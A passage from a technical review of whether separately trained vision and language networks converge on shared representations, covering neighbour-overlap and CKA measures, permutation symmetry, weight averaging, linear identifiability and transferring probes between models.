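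The drop persisted in checks of several other explanations. It appeared with larger versions of both models, with language models from the Gemma and Mistral families, and with other vision models. Choosing the best pair of layers again for each gallery didn't prevent it. Replacing the captions with descriptions of about 500 words raised the scores overall but didn't prevent the drop either. Comparisons of text with video or audio showed the same pattern in galleries of up to 100,000 items.

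When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of the gallery, the overlap stayed stable whatever the gallery's size. Among a million items, the trend with language-model quality disappeared when they counted ten neighbours but returned when they counted 1%. Ten neighbours were also about 1% of the original gallery of 1,024 items. Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that what Gröger and colleagues call local agreement is agreement about broad categories, because the original gallery was too sparse to test anything finer.

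Shi and colleagues agree about the role of $k/n$ but object to treating the fall in overlap as a collapse of alignment. When the gallery grows and $k$ stays fixed, each input's $k$ nearest neighbours lie closer to it, so a larger gallery tests finer distinctions. They repeated the experiment with ten neighbours on nested sets of 256 to 16,384 pictures and measured how quickly the overlap fell for different types of pair. The last column of the table shows the share of the overlap that remains when the set becomes 64 times larger, calculated from their median slopes.

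| Pair | Slope | Overlap remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Vision model and language model | −0.57 | 9% |
| Two vision models | −0.21 | 42% |
| Two seeds of Pythia-410M | −0.01 | 96% |
| Unrelated models | −1.00 | 2% |

The finer test can't be the whole reason agreement falls between vision and language models, since two seeds of the same language model lose almost none of their agreement under it. A control by Koepke and colleagues supports this. OpenLLaMA-3B and the larger OpenLLaMA-13B gave an input the same single nearest neighbour 59–62% of the time at every gallery size up to a million. Two sizes of DINOv2 did so 35–45% of the time. The two groups differ mainly over what counts as convergence. Both found that language and vision models share coarse neighbourhoods but lose most of their agreement on close ones.

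The seed result is more useful for readouts. The four Pythia pairs suggest that language models trained from different seeds agree on fine neighbourhoods about as well as on coarse ones, so they share more structure than broad categories. Every model in these pairs has 410 million parameters, so the result doesn't show whether larger models agree more.

### What pictures and captions have in common

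Koepke and colleagues looked more closely at the shared part using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and captions that a language model wrote for each photograph. Besides CKA, they used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in each model and correlates the rankings of the two lists. They then compared vision-language pairs with pairs of vision models to see how much agreement to expect from models that receive the same kind of input.

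The vision-language pairs reached 83–92% of the level for two vision models by CKA, but only 51–58% by RSA. The difference comes from a few dominant directions. The RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B was 0.75 when the researchers kept only the three directions along which each model varies most, but fell to 0.55 when they included all directions. CKA barely changed, because those three directions carry 80% of its weight. For pairs of vision models and pairs of language models, including the remaining directions hardly lowered RSA, so those directions contain real structure shared only by models of the same kind.

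A high CKA between a language model and a vision model can thus depend on three directions out of hundreds or thousands. Kornblith and colleagues found a less extreme case of this between networks trained from different random seeds.

Agreement between vision and language models rose as captions became more detailed, then levelled off at 100 to 250 words, well below the level for two vision models. If missing information were the only obstacle, one would expect agreement to keep rising. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model arrange fine detail differently, but their figures show less clearly where the difference lies. Vision-language pairs reached 77–85% of the level for two vision models on the ordering of pictures within a class. On the layout of whole classes, they scored 0.79, which is 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar vision models. On this evidence, vision and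 language models share fine detail within a class about as well as they share the arrangement of the classes.

### Newer language models, and pictures with several captions

Huh and colleagues' hypothesis predicts that alignment keeps rising as language models improve. Koepke and colleagues tested this by repeating the original procedure with 55 language models. They fitted a line to the results for the models in the original study, then checked how well it predicted the alignment of newer models that outperform Llama-3-70B on at least one benchmark.

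They measured the fit by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the new models' average alignment, and negative for worse ones. The fit depended on how they measured a language model's quality. $R^2$ was 0.49 for predicting Wikipedia text and 0.30 for choosing plausible endings to short scenes, so the trend partly continued. For four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, it ranged from −1.75 to −0.58. The newer models were better at those tasks, but their alignment with DINOv2 was no higher than at the upper end of the old line. Excluding models with additional training on instructions or reasoning didn't improve the fit.

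This is evidence that alignment with these vision models has levelled off, though not necessarily that convergence has. Koepke and colleagues varied only the language side, and a fixed vision model can limit the score however good the language model becomes. They found the same levelling-off with all four sizes of DINOv2, but left improving both sides together to future work. The short Wikipedia captions may also limit the scores, since the researchers' own longer captions raised them.

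They also questioned the use of exactly one caption per picture, since real pictures have many valid captions and most captions fit many pictures. Using a dataset with 11 generated captions for each picture and 12 generated pictures for each prompt, they added the extra items a few at a time, and overlap fell. The fall is partly mechanical. If the gallery contains a dozen pictures for one prompt, a picture's nearest neighbours will be the other pictures for that prompt, while the caption's nearest neighbour has to be a caption for something else. A modified score that treats pictures for the same prompt as one item and adapts to the density of the gallery stayed stable.

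In an April 2026 version of their paper, Koepke and colleagues presented this drop as a loss of alignment. The revised version attributes it to a limitation of mKNN, which can't distinguish misaligned models from an uneven number of captions and pictures. The drop therefore weakens the original evidence for the hypothesis but isn't evidence against it.

### Shared links and shared distances

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that Gröger and colleagues' contrast between local and global agreement changes two things at once. The local measure, mKNN, covers only close inputs and ignores their exact distances, whereas the global measure, CKA, covers all inputs and uses numerical values. The loss of the CKA trend could therefore come from either difference.

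To separate them, You and colleagues needed a score that covers the whole set of inputs but ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs, directly or through other inputs. To build it, one goes through all possible links from shortest to longest and keeps each one that joins two unconnected groups. In the toy network, this first links the dog to the cat and the car to the truck, then adds one longer link between animals and vehicles. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

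All 204 vision-language pairs shared more links than expected by chance, and larger models generally shared more. You et al. conclude that the models converge globally as well as locally when convergence is measured only by which inputs are related.

Shi and colleagues reply that a tree's links are mostly nearest-neighbour links. An input's link to its nearest neighbour is its shortest, so the procedure reaches that link while the input is still unconnected and has to keep it. Such links make up two of the three in the toy network, and they made up about 88% of the links that the two trees shared in the real models. The remaining shared links connect separate clusters and do carry global information. Links of this kind matched more often than chance in at least 93% of pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they match more often in larger models. The tree score is therefore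 good evidence of some shared global structure, but its rise with size may just reflect the rise in nearest-neighbour overlap.

You and colleagues then added distances. They kept the same shared neighbours and links but gave each one a weight that shrinks as the two models disagree about its length:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X - \log D_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

$D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the lengths in the two models, each divided by a typical large distance in that model. The tolerance $\tau$ sets how strict the test is and is unrelated to the calibration threshold.

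| Tolerance | Weight if lengths differ by 10% | Remaining neighbour agreement | Remaining tree agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | below 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The fall to under 6% occurs at a tolerance so strict that even a 1% difference in length reduces the weight to 0.37. The table allows an estimate of the typical difference. If the differences in log length followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.16, which corresponds to lengths that differ by about 17%, the remaining neighbour agreement would be 86%, 38% and 6%, almost exactly as observed. The estimate is rough because each score is a calibrated maximum over layers, but it suggests that the models' distances for shared neighbours are moderately different, not unrelated. The trend with model size is a more serious problem for the convergence view, because it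 flattened as the test became stricter. Larger models have more neighbours in common, but there is much less sign that their distances between those neighbours are also more similar.

Shi and colleagues fitted increasing curves to convert one model's distances into another's. Such a curve would work if both models ranked all distances in the same order but one compressed the long ones. The curves explained almost nothing beyond what a straight line did, at most about 0.1% of the discrepancy in the median pair. The models disagree about which pairs of inputs are further apart. An invertible linear map could still connect them, so this disagreement doesn't rule out a translated readout.

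### What untrained networks and shared data contribute

Networks can be similar before training. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems, then repeated the comparison with random weights. The average CKA was 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. Neighbour overlap, counting five neighbours, was also higher between untrained models (0.592) than between trained ones (0.435). Usama and Chang infer that much of the measured convergence comes from shared architecture and that training drives models apart.

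The CKA figures are uncalibrated, and many of these models have more units per layer than there are problems (800), so chance could account for part of the CKA similarity. But untrained models share more neighbours than chance can explain, since the overlap expected by chance is only 5 in 799, or 0.006.

A single layer with random weights suggests why. The inner product between two inputs is a sum of one contribution from each unit. Dividing by the number of units $D$ gives an average over $D$ random draws, which varies from seed to seed by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{D}$. Two wide random layers therefore have almost the same table of inner products, up to an overall factor, even though their individual units do not match. Their CKA approaches 1 as they get wider, although neither has learned anything.

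Calibration by shuffling doesn't correct for the similarity between untrained networks. Shuffling shows what score to expect when the inputs don't correspond, but two untrained networks agree because they receive the same inputs and process them in similar ways, so their similarity would pass the test. Isolating what training adds requires comparing trained networks with untrained ones of the same size. The problem should be much smaller between vision and language models, which don't receive the same input. In that respect, the cross-modal comparison is the better test of learning, though also the harder one to pass.

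The trained models' score depends heavily on the layer, so the drop from 0.864 in untrained models to 0.612 in trained ones doesn't show that training always makes language models less alike. Usama and Chang report an average of 0.944 in the trained models' middle layers, which is higher than the untrained models' score. They also divided each model at the layer where a probe could first tell whether its answer would be right. The average CKA was 0.875 before that point and only 0.274 after it. Trained models seem to process their inputs similarly but prepare their answers differently.

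The models were more alike on problems that few of them solved. CKA averaged 0.897 on problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least 10 solved. Neighbour overlap was also higher on the hard problems, at 0.645 against 0.584. If models become alike by getting closer to the truth, one would expect the reverse. Mathematics did show the expected order, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones, so the pattern depends on the subject.

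Shared training data may also cause similarity, but the evidence for this is more limited. Usama and Chang cite 2025 work by Li, Vu and colleagues as showing that overlap between datasets and between tasks causes similarity. Koepke and colleagues likewise suggest that overlapping internet data explains why language and vision models agree about broad categories. Their controls fit this idea. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA agreed closely, and two sizes of DINOv2 agreed more than DINOv2 did with CLIP, which has a different training recipe. But models in one family also share their architecture and objective, so these comparisons can't show how much the data contributes. Measuring that would require training networks of one design on datasets with different amounts of overlap.

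For two networks trained on the same data from different seeds, a shared readout doesn't depend on whether they learned a concept from the world or from peculiarities of their dataset, as long as both learned it. The source of the concept matters when the readout is applied to a network with different training data, because similarity that came from a common dataset may not be present there.

### What remains established about scale

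The best-supported finding is the narrow one that, on about a thousand captioned pictures, language models that predict text better agree more with vision models about which inputs are among the nearest 1% to a given input. The trend survives calibration, and Koepke and colleagues also found it among a million items. But whether larger models look more alike can depend on how one treats a few units with extreme activations. Huh and colleagues limited these activations before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues left out that step for middle layers in the BLOOMZ family, the trend changed from 0.84 to −0.92 in mKNN and from 0.70 to −1.00 in CKA. This may be because a few extreme values, like the massive activations that Delisle and Tan studied, can dominate the distances between inputs.

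Convergence between vision and language in overall geometry or fine detail has no comparable support, and evidence from the newest language models is mixed on whether even the coarse trend continues. For networks that differ only in their seed, the evidence that size helps still comes mainly from older experiments on image classifiers and from the predictions of Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. The disputes of 2026 mostly don't affect those results, except that width may affect CKA and the results need to be compared with an untrained baseline.

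## Whether growth brings networks into the same coordinates

Two seeds of Pythia-410M match closely in which inputs they represent as similar, even when the test requires fine distinctions, but they could still store every concept in different units. Most of the answer to whether growth removes this difference follows from how training works, without an experiment. Standard training treats the units of a layer alike, so it doesn't favor any position in the layer for a given concept, whatever the layer's width or the amount of data.

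### Why a concept is equally likely to end up on any unit

Let $\theta$ be all the weights of a network. Swapping two units in a hidden layer means exchanging both their incoming and outgoing weights, so that the next layer still applies the right weight to each signal. Let $P\theta$ be the weights after any reordering made of such swaps. The argument has four steps.

1. The reordered network computes the same outputs, so it has the same loss on every batch of data.
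2. The gradient, which lists how the loss responds to a small change in each weight, is therefore the same list in the new order.
3. An optimiser that applies one rule to all units makes the same updates in the new order. If training turns the starting weights $\theta_0$ into $\theta_T$, the same data turn $P\theta_0$ into $P\theta_T$.
4. If the engineer draws every unit's starting weights independently from the same distribution, $\theta_0$ and $P\theta_0$ are equally likely. The trained networks $\theta_T$ and $P\theta_T$ are then equally likely too.

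So for every set of starting weights that leads to a dog detector on unit 1, an equally likely set leads to the same detector on unit 2. Let $h_i(x)$ be the activation of unit $i$ for input $x$. Its average over seeds has to be the same for every unit, and one can call it $m(x)$. A readout with fixed weights then has the average score

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i h_i(x)\Big] = \sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}[h_i(x)] = \Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)\,m(x)$$

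The average score depends on the input only through $m(x)$, which is also the seed average of the layer's mean activation. The engineer's weights only change a constant factor. If they sum to zero, the average score is zero for every input.

The toy network has three distinctions, one per unit, which can be arranged in six ways. The table shows how the dog probe, with weights (1, 2, 0), scores in each arrangement.

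| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Dog | Cat | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or vehicle | Dog or cat | Car or truck | 4 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Animal or vehicle | Car or truck | Dog or cat | 2 | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| Dog or cat | Animal or vehicle | Car or truck | 5 | 3 | −4 | −4 |
| Dog or cat | Car or truck | Animal or vehicle | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Car or truck | Animal or vehicle | Dog or cat | 4 | 4 | −3 | −5 |
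| Car or truck | Dog or cat | Animal or vehicle | 2 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | | | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |

In two of the six orders, only the dog scores above the threshold of 1. Each input's average score over the six orders is three times its mean activation, because the readout's weights add up to 3. The dog has the highest average only because its activations in the toy network happen to be positive. With some activation functions, reversing the sign of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged, just as reordering the units does. Both signs would then be equally likely, and all four averages would be zero.

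An average over seeds could hide large effects in individual networks, so the spread matters as well. If a readout lines up perfectly with a concept in one network and its weights average zero, then after a random reordering of the $D$ units, its cosine with the concept's direction has mean zero and standard deviation exactly $1/\sqrt{D-1}$. For a readout of a single unit, most of this spread comes from the $1/D$ chance that the concept is on the same unit again.

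### Random rotations in wide layers

A layer that can also rotate freely gives almost the same figure. Scale the readout to length 1 and rotate it at random in $d$ dimensions. Its cosine with the original is one coordinate of a random point on a sphere of radius 1. The squares of the $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages $1/d$. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the cosine averages zero and its standard deviation is

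$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

That is about 0.036 for a layer of 768 units, the width of GPT-2 small, and 0.011 for a layer of 8,192. The chance of a cosine above 0.1 or below -0.1 is about 1 in 180 at the smaller width and less than one in a billion billion at the larger.

How well the score still tracks the concept also depends on what else the layer encodes. A randomly rotated readout is equally sensitive to all directions on average, so the concept's expected contribution to the variance of the score is proportional to its share of the variance in the layer. An unchanged readout therefore gets worse as networks widen if wider layers spread their variance over more features, but stays about as bad if a few features dominate at every width. The sign of the score's relationship to the concept is also random. The readout is as likely to rank dogs last as first, so its AUROC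 averaged over rotations is 0.5 at every width.

### Which assumptions matter, and what Adam changes

The reordering argument needs much weaker assumptions than the rotation argument. The table lists common ingredients of training and shows whether each one treats all orders of the units alike, and whether it treats all rotations of them alike.

| Ingredient | All orders alike | All rotations alike |
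|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian starting weights with the same spread | Yes | Yes |
| Independent uniform starting weights with the same range | Yes | No |
| Plain gradient descent, with or without weight decay | Yes | Yes |
| Adam | Yes | No |
| The same nonlinear function applied to each unit | Yes | No |
| A separate learned scale for each unit, all starting at 1 | Yes | No |

Engineers most often train language models with a variant of Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by an estimate of how large that weight's recent gradients were. At the first step, this leaves only the sign of each gradient. Suppose the gradients for two weights, one on each of two units, are (3, 4). Adam then takes a step proportional to (1, 1). In the rotated coordinates that the toy network used earlier, the same gradient is (5, 0), and Adam's step is proportional to (1, 0). Rotating that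 step back gives (0.6, 0.8), which points in a different direction from (1, 1).

The result of training with Adam therefore depends on the axes, and features may line up with individual units more often than random rotations would predict. But swapping the two units only swaps their updates, so Adam can make a concept more likely to occupy one unit without making that unit more likely to be number 17. For networks trained with Adam, the rotation calculation is only an approximation, but the reordering result still holds exactly.

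The reordering argument applies only to units that the architecture treats alike. In a convolutional network, these are the channels of a layer, not the positions in the image. In a transformer, several layers read from and write to a shared vector, the residual stream, so its units must be reordered in the same way in all of those layers at once.

### What becomes predictable in very wide networks

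Theories of very wide networks give the strongest theoretical reason to expect seeds to agree, but they too imply that the first unit in one network need not match the first unit in another. In the versions that allow features to change during training, two sufficiently wide networks have the same table of inner products. The units in a layer behave as independent draws from one distribution, which doesn't depend on the starting weights. Two seeds are then like two large surveys of one city, which give the same distribution of incomes even though the first person in one survey has no connection with the first person in the other.

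Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, tested whether networks of practical width come close to this limit. They scaled starting weights and learning rates with width so that features keep changing even in very wide layers. They compared networks of increasing width by their loss, predictions on individual inputs and internal activations. The width at which networks nearly agreed depended on the task.

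| Task | Width | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Five million small images (CIFAR-5m) | 128 channels | One pass |
| ImageNet | About 512 channels | Four passes |
| Wikipedia text (Wikitext-103) | About 4,000 units | One pass |

The histogram of a layer's activations changed shape during training but stayed nearly the same across widths. On harder tasks, narrower networks drifted away from wider ones as training continued, so networks trained for longer must be wider to stay alike. Vyas and colleagues also found that averaging the outputs of many narrow networks did not reproduce a wide one. Narrow networks evidently share a systematic error, which may be why Kornblith and colleagues found them more similar to each other than to the widest network. The results depend on the scaling rule. With repeated passes over the same data, performance on the training set did not settle even at large widths.

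For a fixed readout, the theory gives a stronger result than the symmetry argument does. Divide the readout's score by the number of units, so that it stays at a comparable size as the layer widens. If the units are independent draws, the score varies from seed to seed by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{D}$:

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_i w_i h_i(x) \;\approx\; \bar w\, m(x) \pm \frac{\text{constant}}{\sqrt{D}}$$

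Here $\bar w$ is the average weight. In a very wide layer, every network gives nearly the average score, which depends on the layer only through its mean activation. Multiplying the weights by $\sqrt{D}$ would make the remaining variation visible again, but that variation is drawn at random for each seed.

Even the mean activation may be unusable as a readout. LayerNorm subtracts it from every representation, so the mean after LayerNorm is zero for every input, before any learned scales and offsets.

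Growth does make networks more alike in quantities that don't depend on the order of the units, such as the inner product between the representations of two inputs. An engineer could choose a reference photograph of a dog in advance and score every other photograph by its inner product with that one, as in the relative representations of Moschella and colleagues. In theory, two wide networks would give nearly the same scores. But the weights of this readout are the network's own representation of the reference photograph, so they differ between networks, and someone has to run the photograph through each network to get them.

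### Averaging two networks as a test

If two networks used the same coordinates, averaging their weights would give a working network. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) trained pairs of networks from different starting weights and with different data orders, then measured the loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights. When the hidden units of the two networks were not matched first, the loss was substantially higher between the two ends than at either end.

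Ainsworth and colleagues then reordered the units of one network to match the other and tried again. A three-layer network with 512 units per layer has about $10^{3498}$ possible orders, but their fastest method found a good one in seconds from the weights alone. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the averaged network worked as well as the originals. On CIFAR-10, ordinary-width networks still had a barrier of higher loss between them. The barrier shrank as the networks got wider, and for a wide ResNet it reached zero. On ImageNet, reordering reduced the barrier by 67%.

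As networks get wider, they therefore seem to come closer to differing only in the order of their coordinates, rather than by a general linear map. Ainsworth and colleagues likewise suggest that a linear map relates the layers of separately trained networks and can become a pure reordering in the limit of infinite width. That would make translation simpler, but the networks still wouldn't share the same coordinates, so someone would have to find the new order for each one.

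Wide-network theory suggests that reordering units can be enough to align two networks, but that the networks may need to be very wide. With enough independent draws from one distribution, each unit in one network has a close match in the other. If the possible units vary in $p$ independent ways, the typical gap between a unit and its closest match shrinks with width $D$ roughly as $D^{-1/p}$. Going from 100 units to 10,000 makes the gap ten times smaller when $p$ is 2, but only 1.6 times smaller when $p$ is 10. Language-model neurons may vary in many more than 10 ways, which would be consistent with the small share of neurons that recur across GPT-2 models trained from different seeds.

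Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed two good solutions that no reordering connects, though ordinary training does not find them. So the agreement they measured comes from training, and the architecture does not guarantee it. They could not find this agreement early in training.

### Equal outputs and nearly equal outputs

Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger networks trained from different seeds agree more in their predictions. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved that if two networks' predictions agree exactly, their last-layer representations are the same up to a linear map.

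Their theorem covers networks that choose among outputs $y$ with probability

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the last layer's representation, with $M$ units, and $g(y)$ is a learned vector for each output. Most language models and image classifiers have this form. Suppose a second network, with $f'$ and $g'$, assigns the same probabilities to every output for every input. Dividing the probability of one output $a$ by that of another output $b$ cancels the denominators. Taking logarithms then gives

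$$\big(g'(a)-g'(b)\big)\cdot f'(x) = \big(g(a)-g(b)\big)\cdot f(x)$$

Each pair of outputs gives one such equation. Choose $M$ pairs whose difference vectors point in independent directions in both networks, and put these vectors into the columns of the matrices $L'$ and $L$. Then

$$L'^\top f'(x) = L^\top f(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad f'(x) = (L'^\top)^{-1}L^\top f(x)$$

The matrix in front of $f(x)$ is the same for every input, so a single linear map connects the two representations. Equal outputs therefore guarantee that a translated readout can work. They don't guarantee that an unchanged readout will work, because the map need not be the identity.

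The proof requires at least $M+1$ outputs. GPT-2 easily meets this condition, with about 50,000 tokens and at most 1,600 units in the last layer, but an image classifier with ten classes and 64 units in its last layer does not. The theorem also has no counterpart for earlier layers, where most researchers place their probes.

In experiments with finite data, Roeder and colleagues found that networks moved towards this limit as they grew. They trained pairs of networks to recognise which lower patch of an image belongs with a given upper patch. The average canonical correlation between the two networks' representations rose with the amount of data and with the width of the hidden layers, which ranged from 64 to 8,192 units. The layer they compared always had 64 units, so differences in its width cannot have inflated the result. Representations from four sizes of GPT-2 were also more linearly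 similar in the last layer than in three earlier ones, though this compared models of different sizes, not different seeds of one size.

In practice, two networks' outputs are only nearly equal, which is a much weaker condition than exact equality. Suppose two classifiers both give a photograph a 99.98% probability of showing a dog. One gives "cat" 0.019% and "truck" 0.001%, and the other does the reverse. The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 0.0005, yet the first network places the photograph much closer to cats than to trucks, while the second places it closer to trucks.

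In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved this. They built two networks whose representations form one cluster per class, with the clusters in a different order in each network. They then lengthened the output vectors $g(y)$, which makes both networks more confident without moving the representations.

| Length of output vectors | KL divergence | Average canonical correlation |
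|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The networks' outputs become almost identical while their representations stay linearly unrelated. The same construction shows that two networks can both get arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still have unrelated representations.

Trained networks can show a milder version. Nielsen and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier twice with only two units in the layer before the output. The truck cluster was between cars and ships in one network and between cars and horses in the other. The average canonical correlation was 0.55, although the test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, so equal performance doesn't guarantee equal representations. The KL divergence between the two networks was above 1.1, however, so this pair can't tell us whether networks with nearly equal predictions can have different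 representations. Two units are also an extreme restriction, since they force ten clusters into a plane, where each can have only a few neighbours.

Nielsen and colleagues also proved that a stricter measure of closeness does bound the difference between representations. It compares log-probabilities, so it also counts disagreement about very unlikely outputs. If the distance between two networks on this measure is $\epsilon$, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most $2M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the number of units in the layer. The dissimilarity score cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below 0.25 for a layer of two units, or below about 0.0001 for a layer of 4,096. In a small artificial task with 20 seeds at each of five widths, wider networks were closer on this measure, and their representations were more alike. Width therefore seems to improve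 agreement up to a linear map even where the bound is too loose to guarantee it.

### What more data can and cannot settle

A network's starting weights can also permanently affect its geometry. Shi and colleagues proved this for a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input with one matrix and reconstructs it with another. In the simplest case, the network has one encoder weight $e$ and one decoder weight $w$, and it reconstructs $x$ as $we\,x$. Any pair with $we = 1$ reconstructs $x$ perfectly, including $e = 2$ and $w = 0.5$.

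If gradient descent takes very small steps, $e^2$ and $w^2$ grow at the same rate, so their difference never changes. A network that starts at $e = 1$ and $w = 0$ ends training at about $e = 1.27$ and $w = 0.79$. A second network that starts at $e = w = 0.1$ ends at $e = w = 1$. The second network's representation is smaller by a factor of 1.27, however much data the two receive. With several units, the starting weights stretch some directions more than others, so the CKA between two seeds stays below 1 even with more data.

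Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removes this effect because it favours solutions in which the two matrices balance. It doesn't fix the coordinates, because rotating the representation and the decoder together changes neither the distances between inputs nor the penalty. Networks trained from two seeds can therefore have the same distances between inputs and still differ by a rotation. Shi and colleagues confirmed their main predictions in the autoencoder itself, but several of these predictions failed in trained networks that did not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem shows that more data need not remove an effect of the seed, but it is weaker evidence about how large the effect is in a deep network.

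Doshi and colleagues found a similar limit to what data can do. In their experiment with two artificial languages, a probe carried over unchanged from one language to the other only if training mixed the languages. Separate transformers, each trained on one language, had much the same geometric resemblance to each other as the two languages had inside one transformer. An idealised model that keeps the languages in perpendicular parts of the layer's space reproduces the measured similarity well, so two languages can share their geometry even when they have no directions in common.

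They explain the data requirement by arguing that only sentences with both languages lead training to put a shared variable in the same place for both. The number of such sentences is the mixing rate times the total number of sentences. Mixing at 1% therefore requires ten times as much data as mixing at 10%, and without mixing no finite amount is enough. The reordering argument implies that no finite amount is enough for two seeds trained separately either.

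### What does fix coordinates

Two networks can share coordinates if something distinguishes their units in the same way before training. The most important case is when both start from the same weights. The symmetry argument assumes that each network starts from newly drawn weights, but two fine-tuned copies of one trained model start with every concept in the same place, and a short period of further training may not move the concepts far.

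One sign of this is that averaging the weights of fine-tuned models can work well. Ainsworth and colleagues cite Wortsman and others, who reached state-of-the-art accuracy on ImageNet this way. But they also cite evidence that the loss can rise along the straight line between two fine-tuned models, so a common origin doesn't guarantee that averaging will work. The text-embedding models built on BERT, whose vectors Jha and colleagues could match without translation, are probably another example of models with a shared start.

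In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers that contained no description of owls. They then fine-tuned a second model on the numbers. It tended to acquire the preference if both models came from the same base model, but generally not if they came from different ones. Presumably the numbers can convey the trait because imitating them changes the second model's weights in much the same way as acquiring the trait changed the first model's. That only works if the same weights do the same things in both models. The experiment didn't compare readouts directly, so it is indirect evidence about coordinates.

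Like output tokens, pixels have the same positions in every seed. A convolutional layer preserves some of this order, because a unit near the top left of the layer responds to the top left of the image. An engineer can therefore know in advance which units respond to a given part of the image, but not which channel detects dogs.

Naming two tokens is enough to define a readout at the last layer. For "dog" and "cat", the weights are the difference between the two tokens' output vectors, and the score is the log of the ratio of their probabilities. This works in any language model that has both tokens, without a fitted map. But the score measures which of the two words the model is more likely to produce next, which may differ from what the model represents about the input.

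Depth is also partly consistent across networks. Each layer works on the output of the layers before it, so an engineer can't reorder layers as freely as the units within one. In Kornblith and colleagues' test, CKA matched layers across seeds almost perfectly. Doshi and colleagues suggest that this regularity arises because predicting the next word requires a network to work up from the surface of a sentence to its abstract structure and then back down to a word, which puts abstract variables in the middle. An engineer could reasonably choose in advance to place a probe halfway through a network, but would still have to find the direction after training. Even the depth is only approximate, since networks can also move features between layers.

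Finally, the architecture can treat some units differently. Many language models encode token order by rotating pairs of units inside their attention layers, each pair at its own speed. Fast and slow pairs suit different distances in the text, so they aren't interchangeable. Such a difference helps a fixed readout only if it also determines which concept a unit learns. Larger starting weights would make unit 1 distinctive in every seed without making it a dog detector. The direct way to reserve a unit for dogs is to train it on labelled pictures of them in every network, which in effect makes it another output.

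## What it takes to carry a readout from one network to another

There is no reason to expect separately trained networks to share coordinates, so an engineer must fit a map between them before reusing a probe. Early experiments with such maps gave mixed results, even between two sizes of Gemma. Larger experiments from 2026 traced many such failures to the text used to fit the map. Network size seems to matter much less.

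### Two readouts and 110 pairs of models

In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) moved readouts between 11 instruction-tuned language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families. Each model served as a source for the other ten, giving 110 ordered pairs.

One readout was a sentiment probe whose weights were the difference between a model's average representation of 50 positive film reviews and its average representation of 50 negative ones. The other was a correctness direction. The researchers gave the model a question followed by one of its possible answers, subtracted the average representation of the wrong answers from that of the right one, and averaged the differences over 50 questions. To answer a new question, they picked the candidate answer that scored highest along this direction. They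 tested this on ARC, a set of school science questions, and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

For each pair of models, Armstrong and colleagues fitted a linear map from the source to the target using ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights in the map. They fitted it using only unlabelled text that both models had processed. Someone who has only a probe's weights must move them with the transposed map, but class averages are points in the layer's space, so they can go through the map directly. They therefore mapped the source's class averages into the target's space and took the difference there.

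For the correctness direction, they set zero recovery at the accuracy the target reaches without any readout, when it picks the answer it gives the highest average log-probability. Llama-3.1-70B gets 58% of the ARC questions right this way and 82% with its own correctness direction. A carried direction that reached 76% would recover 75% of that difference, and one that reached less than 58% would have a negative recovery.

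For comparison, they also tried random directions in the target and random source directions carried through the map. They ran the main experiments with five seeds. Each seed redraws the prompts and the random directions but keeps the same 11 models, so the variation across seeds doesn't measure differences between training runs.

| Text for fitting the map | ARC recovery | TruthfulQA recovery | Sentiment accuracy |
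|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions from nine domains | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Ordinary questions, plus prompts of the readout's own kind | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Ordinary questions, random source direction | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

Once the map's data included film reviews, the carried sentiment probes matched the targets' own, which averaged 89.5%. The same change raised ARC recovery from 16% to 88%. Every row except the last uses the same models and readouts, so the difference comes from the choice of text.

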